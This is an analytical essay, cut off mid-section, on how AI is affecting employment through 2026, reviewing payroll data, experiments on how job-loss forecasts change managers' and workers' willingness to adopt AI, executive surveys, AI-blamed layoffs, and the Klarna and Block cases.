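Together, these studies rule out mass displacement in the US up to mid-2026. If AI had removed even a tenth of the jobs in the most exposed occupations, employment in those occupations could hardly have grown 4% in the payroll sample. The layoff results end in November 2025, but the low unemployment rate a year later makes a large wave of layoffs since then very unlikely.

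There is fairly good evidence that AI has modestly reduced employment among beginners. A shortage of openings for beginners can also do harm that takes years to appear. People who can't get a first job don't gain the experience they need for the next one, and firms may later run short of people able to check AI's work.

Part of the gap may exist because some firms have stopped hiring trainees in the expectation that software will soon do their work. Comparisons of occupations can't show whether the gap arose because AI already does the work or because employers believe it soon will. If that belief is a large part of the cause, junior hiring could recover when the software falls short of expectations. It would not recover in this way if the software were already doing the trainees' work.

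None of the studies covers the strongest agents. The payroll data end in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Only the national job figures are more recent, and two or three months of them can't show much about tools that firms are still trying out.

### The argument from time lags, and what would test it

People who hold the replacement view can argue that researchers are measuring the effects of the wrong technology. For most of the period, AI meant a chatbot that answered questions, and only somewhat over a third of US workers were using generative AI in their jobs at the end of 2025. Agents that finish long assignments are new, and firms need time to test them. Firms will probably stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, because that is cheaper and causes less trouble. On this view, the widening gap for young workers is what the start of replacement should look like.

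This is a good reply to anyone who treats the 2026 figures as proof that replacement won't happen. But the gradual view also predicts a delay, so a delay can't be evidence for the replacement view. The two views differ over how long it lasts. Amodei's forecast gives the delay a limit, because he originally expected half of entry-level office jobs to go, and unemployment to reach at least 10%, by May 2030 at the latest. If that is right, the signs should be unmistakable well before then. These would be reasonable tests:

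| Measure | Latest figure | For the replacement view | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in jobs for workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, June 2028 | 19% (June 2026) | 35% or more | 28% or less |
| The same shortfall for workers aged 35–49, June 2028 | None (June 2026) | 10% or more | Still none |
| US unemployment, December 2028 | 4% (November 2026) | 7% or more while the economy grows | Below 5% |

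If the shortfall grew at a steady rate from 19% in June 2026 to 50% in May 2030, it would be 35% in June 2028. At the past year's pace, it would be about 28% in 2028 and 36% in 2030, so it would have to grow nearly twice as fast for Amodei's forecast to come true. This test is generous to the forecast because it starts from the shortfall in ADP's sample, which is much larger than the one in the national survey.

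If unemployment is below 5% at the end of 2028, it would have to double within 17 months for Amodei's forecast to come true. Apart from the sudden jump at the start of the pandemic in 2020, unemployment last rose that fast in the financial crisis, from 5% in April 2008 to 10% in October 2009. AI would have to affect the labour market about as severely as that crisis did. High unemployment would be evidence of replacement only if output was still growing, since an ordinary recession also puts people out of work. A low rate would count against Amodei's forecast more than against the replacement view in general, because unemployment could also stay low if former office workers had taken worse jobs.

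By June 2026, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 10%. This is the most informative of the three figures because most office workers aren't beginners, and AI can't replace a large share of them while experienced people in exposed occupations keep their jobs.

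## Whether expecting job loss makes people more or less willing to adopt AI

About 30% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2025. The share rose to between 35% and 40% and levelled off later in the year, according to Hartley and colleagues, who surveyed about 25,100 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. The typical user spent five hours a week with it, and about a third of users worked with it every weekday.

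AI use rises steeply with education and pay. In December 2024, nearly half of workers with a graduate degree used AI at work, compared with 37% of other college graduates and roughly 20% of people without a degree. Use also varies by country. In 2025, fewer than 25% of workers in Italy, Canada and Japan used it, compared with about 40% or more in Ireland, the UK and Australia.

Managers report far more AI use than workers do. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the US and the UK, and nearly 75% said their teams used AI at least a few times a week. Part of the gap exists because a team can count as using AI even if some of its members never do. The managers also came from an online panel whose members are more comfortable with digital tools than most people. Surveys of senior executives show even higher figures.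 All of these surveys predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Learning in self-defence or keeping AI out

Most workers can still choose whether to use AI, and a forecast that it will take their jobs could make them more or less willing to. Some may learn to use it, hoping that employers will keep the people who are good with it. Others may avoid it or obstruct it, for example by leaving its mistakes uncorrected or telling their boss that it doesn't work.

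Either reaction can be sensible, depending on what people think learning would do for them. Suppose the tax adviser is considering a course on the new software, and losing her job would cost her $50,000:

| What she believes | Chance of losing her job without the course | Chance with the course | Value of the course to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who can't use it | 40% | 20% | $10,000 |
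| AI replaces everyone in her job | 90% | 90% | $0 |
| Her skill with the software helps the firm replace her | 40% | 60% | −$10,000 |

Fear of job loss encourages people to learn to use AI only when they think that learning will protect them. A worker who believes AI will replace everyone in her job has far more to fear than one who believes it will replace only people who can't use it, but her fear gives her no reason to take an AI course.

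There is some evidence that people adopt AI to protect themselves against job loss. Three graduate students at Washington University in St. Louis surveyed nearly 2,000 US citizens in December 2025. Adoption at work was correlated with how people thought AI would affect their current productivity, but more strongly with whether they saw it as a way to learn something useful for their careers, according to WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*. The correlation doesn't show that career concerns led people to adopt AI, since those who already use it may have convinced themselves that it will help their careers.

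There is also evidence from an older technology that workers obstruct adoption. Merritt and colleagues cite research on football factories in Pakistan, where a technology that clearly saved money hardly spread because workers misinformed the owners about it.

Surveys can't show which reaction a forecast causes, because people who expect job loss differ from others in many ways. Researchers therefore use information experiments, in which they randomly assign people different information and then compare their beliefs and choices.

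### Managers who watched a video about job losses

On 24 and 25 November 2025, Merritt and colleagues showed each manager in their study one of three videos, which had the same narrator and were each about two minutes long. A neutral video described the main AI companies and their products. Another summarised research on how much AI raises productivity. The third summarised research on how many jobs AI could affect and on its early effects on employment. The managers then said how likely they were to adopt or expand AI in their teams, whether they would argue for it in their organisations, and how they expected their staff numbers to change over the next year.

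The video about job losses lowered both intended adoption and willingness to argue for AI by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations, compared with the neutral video. It lowered staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant average effect on any of these.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread around the average. About 67% of the managers who saw the video about job losses were less keen on AI than the average manager who saw the neutral video, compared with 50% if the video had had no effect. For staffing plans, the figure was 58%.

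This is a large effect for a two-minute video. Merritt and colleagues note that information changed people's preferences much less in similar experiments on climate change, immigration and redistribution.

Before watching anything, about 70% of the managers expected their teams to use more AI in the coming year, and fewer than 3% expected them to use less. The drop doesn't mean that managers gave up on AI. If a standard deviation were one point on a five-point scale, a manager who would otherwise have answered 4 would answer about 3.5, which is still above the midpoint.

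The productivity video probably failed because most managers already believed its message. Over 70% had a positive view of AI at the start. The video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. But even in this group, the most open to good news, the effect was only about half as large as the effect that the bad news had on managers in general.

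The fall in staffing plans is harder to explain because these managers also planned to adopt less AI. A manager who concludes that AI can do her team's work might be expected to plan for more AI and fewer people. The fall in staffing plans was larger among managers who said their executives gave AI little support, which doesn't fit well with the possibility that managers expected executives to impose AI on them and cut their budgets. Merritt and colleagues think the managers became cautious and preferred to keep things as they were. The fall in intended adoption was largest among managers who had been planning to hire, and they had the most plans to put on hold.

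The managers answered online immediately after watching the video, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. They may also have guessed what result the researchers expected and answered accordingly. But the opposite result was just as easy to guess from the productivity video, which had hardly any effect, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

These results are a problem for the view that hype is useful. Forecasts of replacement may impress investors, but if managers behave as they said they would, the same forecasts make them less willing to bring AI into their teams, and talk of higher productivity doesn't offset that reluctance.

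### German tax advisers who learned how much software could do

The most encouraging result for people who want AI to spread comes from *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), an experiment with German tax advisers that ran from November 2024 to April 2025. The team wrote to everyone on Germany's official register of tax advisers and analysed answers from 1,736 of them, three-quarters of whom were self-employed. The typical firm had nine employees.

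The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Most of them then saw their own guesses next to estimates from the research institute of Germany's federal employment agency:

| Occupation | Share of core tasks that software could do |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% |
| Tax adviser | 62% |
| Auditor | 57% |

Some participants saw the figures for the two junior occupations, some for the two senior ones and some for all four, while a control group saw only their own guesses. Nearly all had guessed too low. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 for advisers. They seem to have found it easier to believe that software could do their clerks' work than their own.

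Believing that more of the work could be automated raised advisers' plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. They also planned more training for their staff and expected new tasks, such as checking compliance and writing instructions for AI. Their hiring and dismissal plans didn't change on average.

They were most likely enthusiastic because they stood to earn more from AI. A fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers charge, so competition can't force them to pass the savings from AI on to clients. If a clerk can use AI to finish a €500 return in half the time, the firm can earn €1,000 in the time it used to take to earn €500. After seeing the figures on automation, the advisers expected higher revenue and profit but almost no rise in wages. Many of them own their firms, so higher profit would raise their own incomes.

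The advisers also had good reason not to plan dismissals. Qualified tax clerks have been scarce in Germany for years, and a firm that wants to serve more clients needs the ones it has. The 100% figure, which measures exposure to automation rather than displacement, would also have been less alarming to an employer than to an outsider. It covers tasks such as bookkeeping and payroll that ordinary software could handle before ChatGPT, and firms still employed the clerks.

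Firms that already used AI regularly did react differently, planning fewer dismissals but also fewer new hires. Their lower hiring plans resemble the slower hiring of young people in the US payroll data.

Brüll and colleagues also checked behaviour, which few such experiments do. They linked the advisers' answers to Germany's largest collection of job adverts and found no change in the number of vacancies that the informed firms advertised. They also recorded clicks on a link and found that advisers who planned to adopt AI did look for AI products. This makes the plans more believable, though clicking takes little effort and a firm may never buy the products.

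The main weakness is that advisers who complete a long survey about automation may be unusually interested in it. Brüll and colleagues used more than 80,000 email addresses, and only about 2% of them yielded responses that were included in the analysis. The sample does resemble the profession fairly well in age, sex and region.

### Workers in Japan and the United States

In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary employees whether they would use AI themselves, which neither of the experiments above did. They surveyed 2,399 full-time workers in the US and 1,726 in Japan in May and June 2024. One group read that a well-known study estimated generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and another read the same sentence with 47%.

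The higher figure is Frey and Osborne's estimate of jobs at high risk of automation. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought people would interpret "exposed" in different ways. Their wording made the question clearer but the claim much stronger than the research behind it.

In Japan, reading the higher figure made people more willing to use AI at work. Of those who read 47%, 75% were willing, compared with 70% of those who read 14%. In the US, 63% of each group was willing. American workers, particularly those with a degree, became more pessimistic about demand for their own jobs in the coming year, but no more or less willing to use AI.

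Aoki and colleagues also estimate how much willingness changes for each percentage point by which people raise their forecast of job replacement. In Japan, each extra point raised willingness by 4.9 points for one-year forecasts, but by only 1.4 points for ten-year forecasts. The figures people read were 33 points apart, which raised one-year forecasts by about 1 point and ten-year forecasts by about 3.6 points. Multiplying each change by its effect gives about 5 points of extra willingness in both cases (1 × 4.9 and 3.6 × 1.4), so both estimates describe the same difference between 70% and 75%. The one-year effect looks larger only because people hardly changed their one-year forecasts, so it doesn't suggest that near threats motivate people more.

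Most people didn't change their forecasts. Even for ten years ahead, 59% of the Japanese workers and 46% of the Americans gave the same answer before and after reading the estimate, and some people's forecasts moved away from it. The estimate was given in a sentence attributed to an unnamed study, which isn't very persuasive. With such small changes in belief, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in the US.

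The difference between the countries could also be due to chance. For ten-year forecasts, the effect was 1.4 points in Japan and about −0.1 in the US, and the margin of error on that 1.5-point difference is about as large as the difference itself.

If the difference is real, it may exist because Japanese workers had used AI less. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, which helped run the experiment, points out that only 31% of the Japanese workers used generative AI in their private lives, compared with 69% of the Americans. People who have never tried AI can respond to a threat by trying it, which daily users have already done. The analysis also excluded people who already used AI at work. Of the remaining Americans, 89% said they were willing to use it, which left few to persuade. But 82% of the remaining Japanese workers said the same, so having fewer people left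 to persuade can explain only part of the difference.

The "willing" group also includes people who said they wanted to use AI if their employer obliged them to, which is closer to compliance than to self-defence. Self-defence should also make people want to learn about AI, but the experiment found no significant effect on wanting to learn in either country. That comparison left out the many people who had already started learning.

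Earlier experiments on automation and training were similarly inconclusive. Brüll and colleagues cite one in which workers changed their training plans after learning how easily their occupations could be automated, and another in which such information had little effect on plans to retrain.

### Forecasts with a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing how people respond to forecasts of AGI. In March 2024 they assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" that could replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. Each of these groups was given a different arrival date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no date.

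Menon and Zhang found that reading a forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, based on combined results for the three forecast dates. Nearer dates generally didn't worry people more than distant ones, according to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

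UC Merced's news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives two accounts of how the dates affected worry about job loss, and they are hard to reconcile. In one, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. In the other, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry, perhaps because it seemed more credible. The study's abstract fits the second account better.

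If people dismiss forecasts that seem too soon, Dario Amodei's warnings may frighten the public less than he hopes or his critics fear. But the experiment took place before AI agents could do much, when a forecast for 2026 would have sounded far-fetched to almost anyone. A forecast for 2028 might sound more plausible to someone who has watched an agent finish a day's work. Menon and Zhang also didn't ask whether people would use AI, so their results show only how forecasts affect worry.

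Reassuring people about automation makes them worry less about unemployment, but it doesn't clearly change what they do. For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 people in the US and Germany in early 2019. Some of them read that new technologies also create jobs and that research across several countries had found no overall loss of employment from robots. This lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, which means about 56% of those who read it were less concerned than the average person who hadn't. Arntz and colleagues conclude that such information is unlikely to shift people's behaviour in the labour market in any clear direction, because people draw different conclusions from the same facts.

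### Fear that comes from using AI

Hartley and colleagues' surveys suggest that use also affects belief. On average, US workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. Those who used AI at work put it at 25%, and those who didn't put it at 18%. Among people of similar occupation, age and education, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. These estimates are well above the job losses that Hartley and colleagues could find.

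This difference is modest. The typical user spends five hours a week with AI, and if she puts her risk at 25%, someone who spends ten hours more would put hers at about 28%.

Hartley and colleagues think that people learn what AI can do by using it. The kinds of task people use it for support this. Nearly half of the less worried users had AI help with writing, compared with about a third of the more worried. The more worried were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology, which are often the core of a job. A tax adviser learns much more about whether AI could replace her by watching it prepare a complicated return correctly than by having it polish her emails.

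Fear could also lead to use, if workers who are afraid of losing their jobs practise with AI to protect themselves. The experiments make this less likely in the US. When Aoki and colleagues led American workers to expect more job replacement, the workers didn't become more willing to use AI. In the other experiment, managers became less willing to adopt it. If fear usually makes Americans less willing to use AI or has no effect, something else must explain why heavy users are more afraid. What they learn from using AI is a good candidate.

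Employers could cause workers both to expect job loss and to use AI. A company that intends to cut jobs may push its staff to use AI, and the staff may notice that cuts are coming. Comparing people in similar occupations doesn't remove this problem, because one accountant may work for a company that is cutting jobs and another for one that isn't. A survey that followed the same workers from before they started using AI would be much better evidence.

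Other surveys give mixed results on whether AI users are more afraid than non-users. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the American think tank EIG, reports that among more than 1,500 workers, those who used AI were much less worried about it, both for themselves and for the economy. About 24% of all the workers called AI a direct threat to their career, while 42% called it a threat to jobs more broadly. In Aoki and colleagues' survey, Americans who used AI in their private lives expected it to replace a share of jobs about 5 percentage points higher than non-users did, but users and non-users in Japan did not differ consistently.

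Differences between the survey questions may explain some of this disagreement. Hartley and colleagues asked for the probability of losing one's job, while EIG asked whether AI was a threat. A heavy user of AI may rate her chance of losing her present job higher than a colleague rates his, yet feel less threatened because she expects her skills to get her another job.

### Why people who know less may like AI more

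*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. However, when Tully, Longoni and Appel asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose people who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI with factual questions instead of asking how much they thought they knew. Students with lower scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another sample, people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months, even after accounting for general knowledge and attitudes to technology. The pattern also appeared across 27 countries.

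People with low scores rated AI as less capable and less ethical than others did, and they feared it more. They were still receptive to it because it seemed magical to them when it did something that seems to need a human quality, such as judging whether a joke is funny. People who understood how software could do this by finding patterns in data felt less awe and were less drawn to AI.

So people can fear AI and still be willing to use it, and a message that makes AI seem miraculous might attract them even while it alarms them. This could help explain how enthusiasts win over people who have never used AI at work. But Tully and colleagues measured how much people knew about AI without trying to change it, so their studies can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less willing to use it.

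The pattern also reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more receptive. Much office work consists of such tasks, including adding up a client's receipts and checking a tax threshold. A clerk who understands the software may therefore be keener to use it, while a customer who doesn't may be more impressed by its sympathetic letters. This would also fit the high use of AI among well-educated workers, although a degree isn't the same as knowledge of AI, and people with degrees are more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful.

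### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments that measured willingness to adopt AI gave three different results:

| Experiment | People | What they learned | Willingness to adopt AI | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merritt and colleagues | Managers, US and UK | AI could displace workers | Fell by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations | Plans fell by 0.2 standard deviations |
| Brüll and colleagues | Tax advisers, Germany | Software could do 57–100% of core tasks | Rose by 9.4 percentage points | No change in plans or job adverts |
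| Aoki and colleagues | Employees, Japan | AI could replace 47% of jobs instead of 14% | Rose by about 5 percentage points | Not asked |
| Aoki and colleagues | Employees, US | AI could replace 47% of jobs instead of 14% | No change | Not asked |

Willingness to adopt AI might have differed because of how much people already used it. It rose where use was low and stayed flat or fell where use was high. Japanese workers use AI less than American ones, and more than two-thirds of the smallest German tax firms never used it, while three-quarters of the managers said their teams used it regularly. But the managers' reaction to the video about job losses was much the same across levels of use. If prior use were the main reason, managers whose teams rarely used AI should have reacted less badly.

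A better explanation is that some people gain from AI and others lose. A tax adviser who owns her firm keeps the profit when software does more of the work. A middle manager usually doesn't, and she has to tell her staff about the change, train them and perhaps choose whom to dismiss. She may also have fewer people to manage, which could make her own job harder to justify.

It also matters whose job is at risk. The Japanese employees were deciding about their own use of AI, and an employee who learns to use it may become harder to replace. A manager deciding for her team would put other people's jobs at risk by adopting AI, and can protect them by not adopting it.

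The messages were also worded differently. "Software could do all of a clerk's core tasks" doesn't specify what the clerk will do next, while a video about displacement strongly implies job loss. No experiment has given owners and employees in the same industry the same message, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the wording. The figures in my table also use different units, so a shift of 9.4 percentage points can't be compared directly with one of 0.4 standard deviations.

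Middle managers probably affect the spread of AI more than owners of nine-person firms do, because so many employees of large companies depend on them for tools, time and permission. Their reaction therefore deserves more weight than a single row in the table suggests. But managers can be overruled, and one who puts off AI may adopt it two months later because a competitor has. There is good evidence that news of displacement makes managers say they will be more cautious, but little evidence of how much adoption this would prevent.

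### Actual use, and forecasts of AGI

Intentions are a reasonable guide to what firms will do. Brüll and colleagues cite research finding that German companies in several industries eventually carried out their stated plans to adopt AI. Intentions are probably a worse guide to what individual employees will do, because using AI at work depends on the employer, the workload and what colleagues think.

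*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) measured use directly, in an experiment with about 450 freelancers hired on the online marketplace Upwork. They sorted images, with an AI recommending an answer for each one. The freelancers knew that a personnel specialist would evaluate them and that the best would get more work at higher pay. For some of them, the evaluator could see how far they had relied on the AI. The paper treats workers' concern about their image as a barrier to adoption. About 30% of the workers who could choose asked to have their reliance on AI left out of their feedback.

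These freelancers were worried about looking bad, not about losing their jobs to AI, but a worker could easily have both worries. An employee who thinks her firm is looking for people to replace won't want her manager to see that AI did most of her report. She may use it in secret, which would raise her actual use but lower the use she admits to in surveys. Using the same experimental design, researchers could tell some workers that AI will soon replace people in their occupation and then record how often they accept its recommendations.

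No published experiment has tested whether believing in AGI changes how much people use AI. Menon and Zhang came closest by using forecasts of transformative AI, but they measured worry and political opinions. The experiments on adoption dealt with how many jobs or tasks AI could take over, and people can believe that number is high without believing that AI will soon match humans at everything.

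If the tax adviser expects AI to take 47% of jobs, she can hope that learning the software in her course will keep her in the other 53%. If she expects AGI within two years, the software may be obsolete before she benefits from the course, and its successor may run without an operator. She might then decide that learning is pointless, or hurry to earn as much as she can with AI while people still need her.

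An experiment on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions to learn may help to separate these reactions. Fossett registered it with colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Northwestern in *Anticipating AI* (2026). It was due to end on 30 September 2026, and the researchers are keeping the design secret so that participants can't find out what it tests.

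## What companies do when their leaders expect AI to replace staff

Most executives who expect AI to reduce their workforce haven't yet seen it do so. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, 63% expected no effect and 26% expected AI to reduce employment. The average forecast was a 0.7% fall in employment, or 1.2% among US firms.

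That average may be too low if some firms expect very large cuts. The executives chose from ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every fall of more than 5% as 7.5%. About 8% of firms were in that group. If they actually expected cuts of 20%, the average would be about 1.7%, which is still far less than the forecast that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear.

The executives in these surveys have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and hiring a year ahead. They have much less experience with AI. They used it an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at work. They also gave their answers before the strongest agents of 2026 came out.

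Executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected "at least some headcount reduction" within two years, according to *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), published by Mercer's parent company, Marsh. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) is typical of the coverage, but the finding covers much smaller changes than that title suggests. A company with 50,000 employees that expects to lose one job would count, and it could lose that job without a layoff by not replacing someone who retires. The respondents also weren't all CEOs. NDTV gives the sample as 825 top executives and 1,650 heads of human resources.

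Both surveys can be right, because an executive who plans to drop five clerks and hire five engineers could truthfully tell Mercer that AI will reduce some headcount and tell Yotzov's team that it won't change total employment. More usefully, Mercer's *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026) found that 65% of executives expected AI to lead them to redeploy or retrain 11–30% of their staff within two years. Only 51% thought their organisation was well prepared for working with AI, down from 65% in 2024.

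### Why firms act before they have results

Executives who can't yet measure what AI will do for their companies still have to decide what to do about it, and their boards and investors will judge the decision long before the results are known. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, argues that people expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep adopting better ones. When nobody knows which method works best, a manager can meet both expectations by choosing one that others believe is efficient and new. Abrahamson calls such a belief a management fashion if it is short-lived and if consultants, business schools, management gurus and the business press spread it.

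His main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve a product. He cites an estimate that 90% of the 500 largest American companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987.

Forecasts of what other companies will do can also lead companies to copy one another. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the Institute for Corporate Productivity's prediction that large companies would start using AI to restructure their workforces in 2026. Executives could learn from this what their competitors might do, but not whether AI could do their own staff's work.

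In *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation*, Swanson and Ramiller (1997) argue that a shared story about a new technology affects its adoption from the start. People usually assume instead that the first users weigh the technology carefully and later ones copy them. The shared story, which Swanson and Ramiller call an organizing vision, gives people an idea of what the technology is for and a respectable reason to buy it, and helps bring together the businesses needed to supply and support it. If the shared story about AI is that it replaces staff, a company that buys AI and keeps everybody looks as though it has done something wrong.

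Swanson and Ramiller also distinguish mindful adoption, which is based on facts about the firm's own work, from mindless adoption, in which the firm mostly follows others. For example, partners in a tax firm adopt software mindfully if they run it on last year's returns and count the errors, but mindlessly if they dismiss two clerks because a bigger firm did.

These theories explain why many companies would announce similar plans at about the same time, but they apply to useful technologies as well as useless ones. Copying a bigger firm can be sensible if that firm has already tested the technology. Abrahamson says managers follow fashions partly because they have real problems and want to learn about techniques that might solve them.

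### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the November totals, and *AI-related job cuts resurge in November* (Alexis, 2026) gives the numbers for AI-related cuts.

| | November 2026 | January–November 2026 | January–November 2025 |
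|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 75,321 | 692,510 | 1,170,821 |
| Cuts blamed on AI | 20,992 | 142,393 | 54,694 |
| Share blamed on AI | 28% | 21% | 5% |

Job cuts blamed on AI rose 160% in a year, while total job cuts fell 41%. More than half of the fall in the total came from government employers, which had announced an enormous number of cuts in 2025, so we can learn little about AI from it. AI's share of the total rose partly because of this drop in government cuts.

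The monthly numbers also vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts up to July, or about 16,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They blamed it for fewer than 9,000 in total from August to October, then about 21,000 in November alone. A few large announcements can change the count. Procter & Gamble probably raised it in November, when it said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. If so, the November figure includes jobs that may exist for another three or four years.

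The bigger problem is that Challenger records employers' stated reasons for layoffs. An employer that cites AI may mean that software already does the work, or only that its leaders expect software to do it soon. It may also be cutting staff to pay for AI. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* that some companies began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital for it. AI led to those layoffs, but it wasn't doing the work of the people who lost their jobs. An employer may also cite AI to avoid talking about falling sales, which is called AI washing.

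Sam Altman told an interviewer in February 2026 that "people are blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. He didn't know how many layoffs involved this practice, known as AI washing. He added that AI was displacing some people and that he expected the effect to become noticeable over the next few years. His remark about blaming AI is slightly more believable because it goes against OpenAI's interest in employers thinking its products can replace staff, though he also has an interest in AI not being blamed for every layoff. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks companies use AI to excuse weak results caused by cautious consumers and geopolitical trouble.

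The lack of mass replacement in national employment data, which sceptics often cite, is poor evidence of AI washing. The 142,393 cuts amount to about 0.1% of US jobs, so national figures would hardly change even if AI had caused all of them. The count also leaves out reduced hiring. In a sub-sample of the UK firms that expected AI to reduce employment, Yotzov and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

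Companies that blame layoffs on AI to please investors usually don't succeed. Ma and his colleagues found that when US companies announced layoffs because of AI, the average share price return was close to zero. The payments company Block was an exception. Its shares rose sharply, which may be enough to encourage imitators. Employers also have a reason to keep quiet about AI, since it angers staff and some customers, so the Challenger count could be too low as well as too high. AI washing almost certainly happens, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

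### Klarna and Block

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna had already stopped most hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

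Klarna reversed only a small part of its shift from staff to software, which critics of AI layoffs often leave out. It kept the AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 agents. Its workforce had shrunk from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check the 853 estimate. Klarna had wrongly assumed that customers would accept software alone, but it was apparently right that it could manage with far fewer people.

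In February 2026 Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, saying that AI tools let smaller teams do more. He preferred one large cut because he thought several small ones would wear down morale. Block's share price jumped after the announcement.

Block could have made much the same cut without AI if it had hired too many people. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and about 13,000 at the end of 2023, so the cut returned it roughly to its size early in the pandemic. Investors would welcome lower costs in either case, so the share price doesn't show which explanation is right. Nine months is also too short to judge the result, because a software company can run for some time on systems that its former employees built. Outages, delayed products or a wave of rehiring during 2027 would suggest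 that Dorsey cut too many jobs.

Surveys of larger groups of companies suggest that many such cuts disappoint. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports a study by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions weren't correlated with higher returns. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* cites a 2025 survey in which 55% of the businesses that had laid people off because of AI admitted to wrong staffing decisions. In another survey it cites, only 8.4% of 600 human-resources leaders who had made such layoffs said the restructuring had delivered as promised. These results are weaker than they sound, because a "wrong decision" could mean dismissing the wrong people rather than too many, and few reorganisations deliver everything their planners promised.

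### What it costs to cut too early

Suppose a firm's 100 customer service agents handle 10,000 requests a month, or 100 each. The firm expects AI to handle 40% of the requests, so it dismisses 40 agents and keeps 60. But the AI handles only 25%. The remaining 7,500 requests need 75 agents, so the firm is 15 agents short and 1,500 requests a month go unanswered.

Assume that an agent costs $4,000 a month and that dismissing one costs $8,000. The firm sends the extra requests to a contractor at $80 each, twice the in-house cost. It spends $10,000 to recruit and train each of 15 new agents, who are ready after three months.

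Alternatively, the firm could dismiss 20 agents, watch the software for three months and then decide about the rest. Over six months, the costs would be:

| | AI takes 25% of requests | AI takes 40% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss 40 agents at once | $2.45 million | $1.76 million |
| Dismiss 20, wait three months, then adjust | $2.06 million | $2.00 million |

If the AI takes only 25%, the staged cut saves $390,000. If the forecast of 40% was right, the staged cut costs the firm $240,000, because it pays 20 agents for three months longer than necessary. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the firm should make the whole cut at once only if it is more than about 62% sure of its forecast (390 ÷ 630).

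An executive could reasonably be that sure after seeing the software handle 40% of requests in a trial, but not after only seeing a demonstration and reading about Klarna. The calculations also leave out customers who give up and go elsewhere, and including them would make a large early cut look worse. They also omit the damage to morale from a second round of layoffs, which was Dorsey's reason for making only one.

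The firm might not need to dismiss anyone. If three agents leave each month, as is common in call centres, it would go from 100 agents to 75 in a little over eight months by not replacing them. It would pay some unneeded wages in the meantime, but no severance, and it could start hiring again at any point.

### Ordering staff to use AI

Some leaders also order their remaining staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told his employees that he expected everyone to use it, and that teams must show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people.

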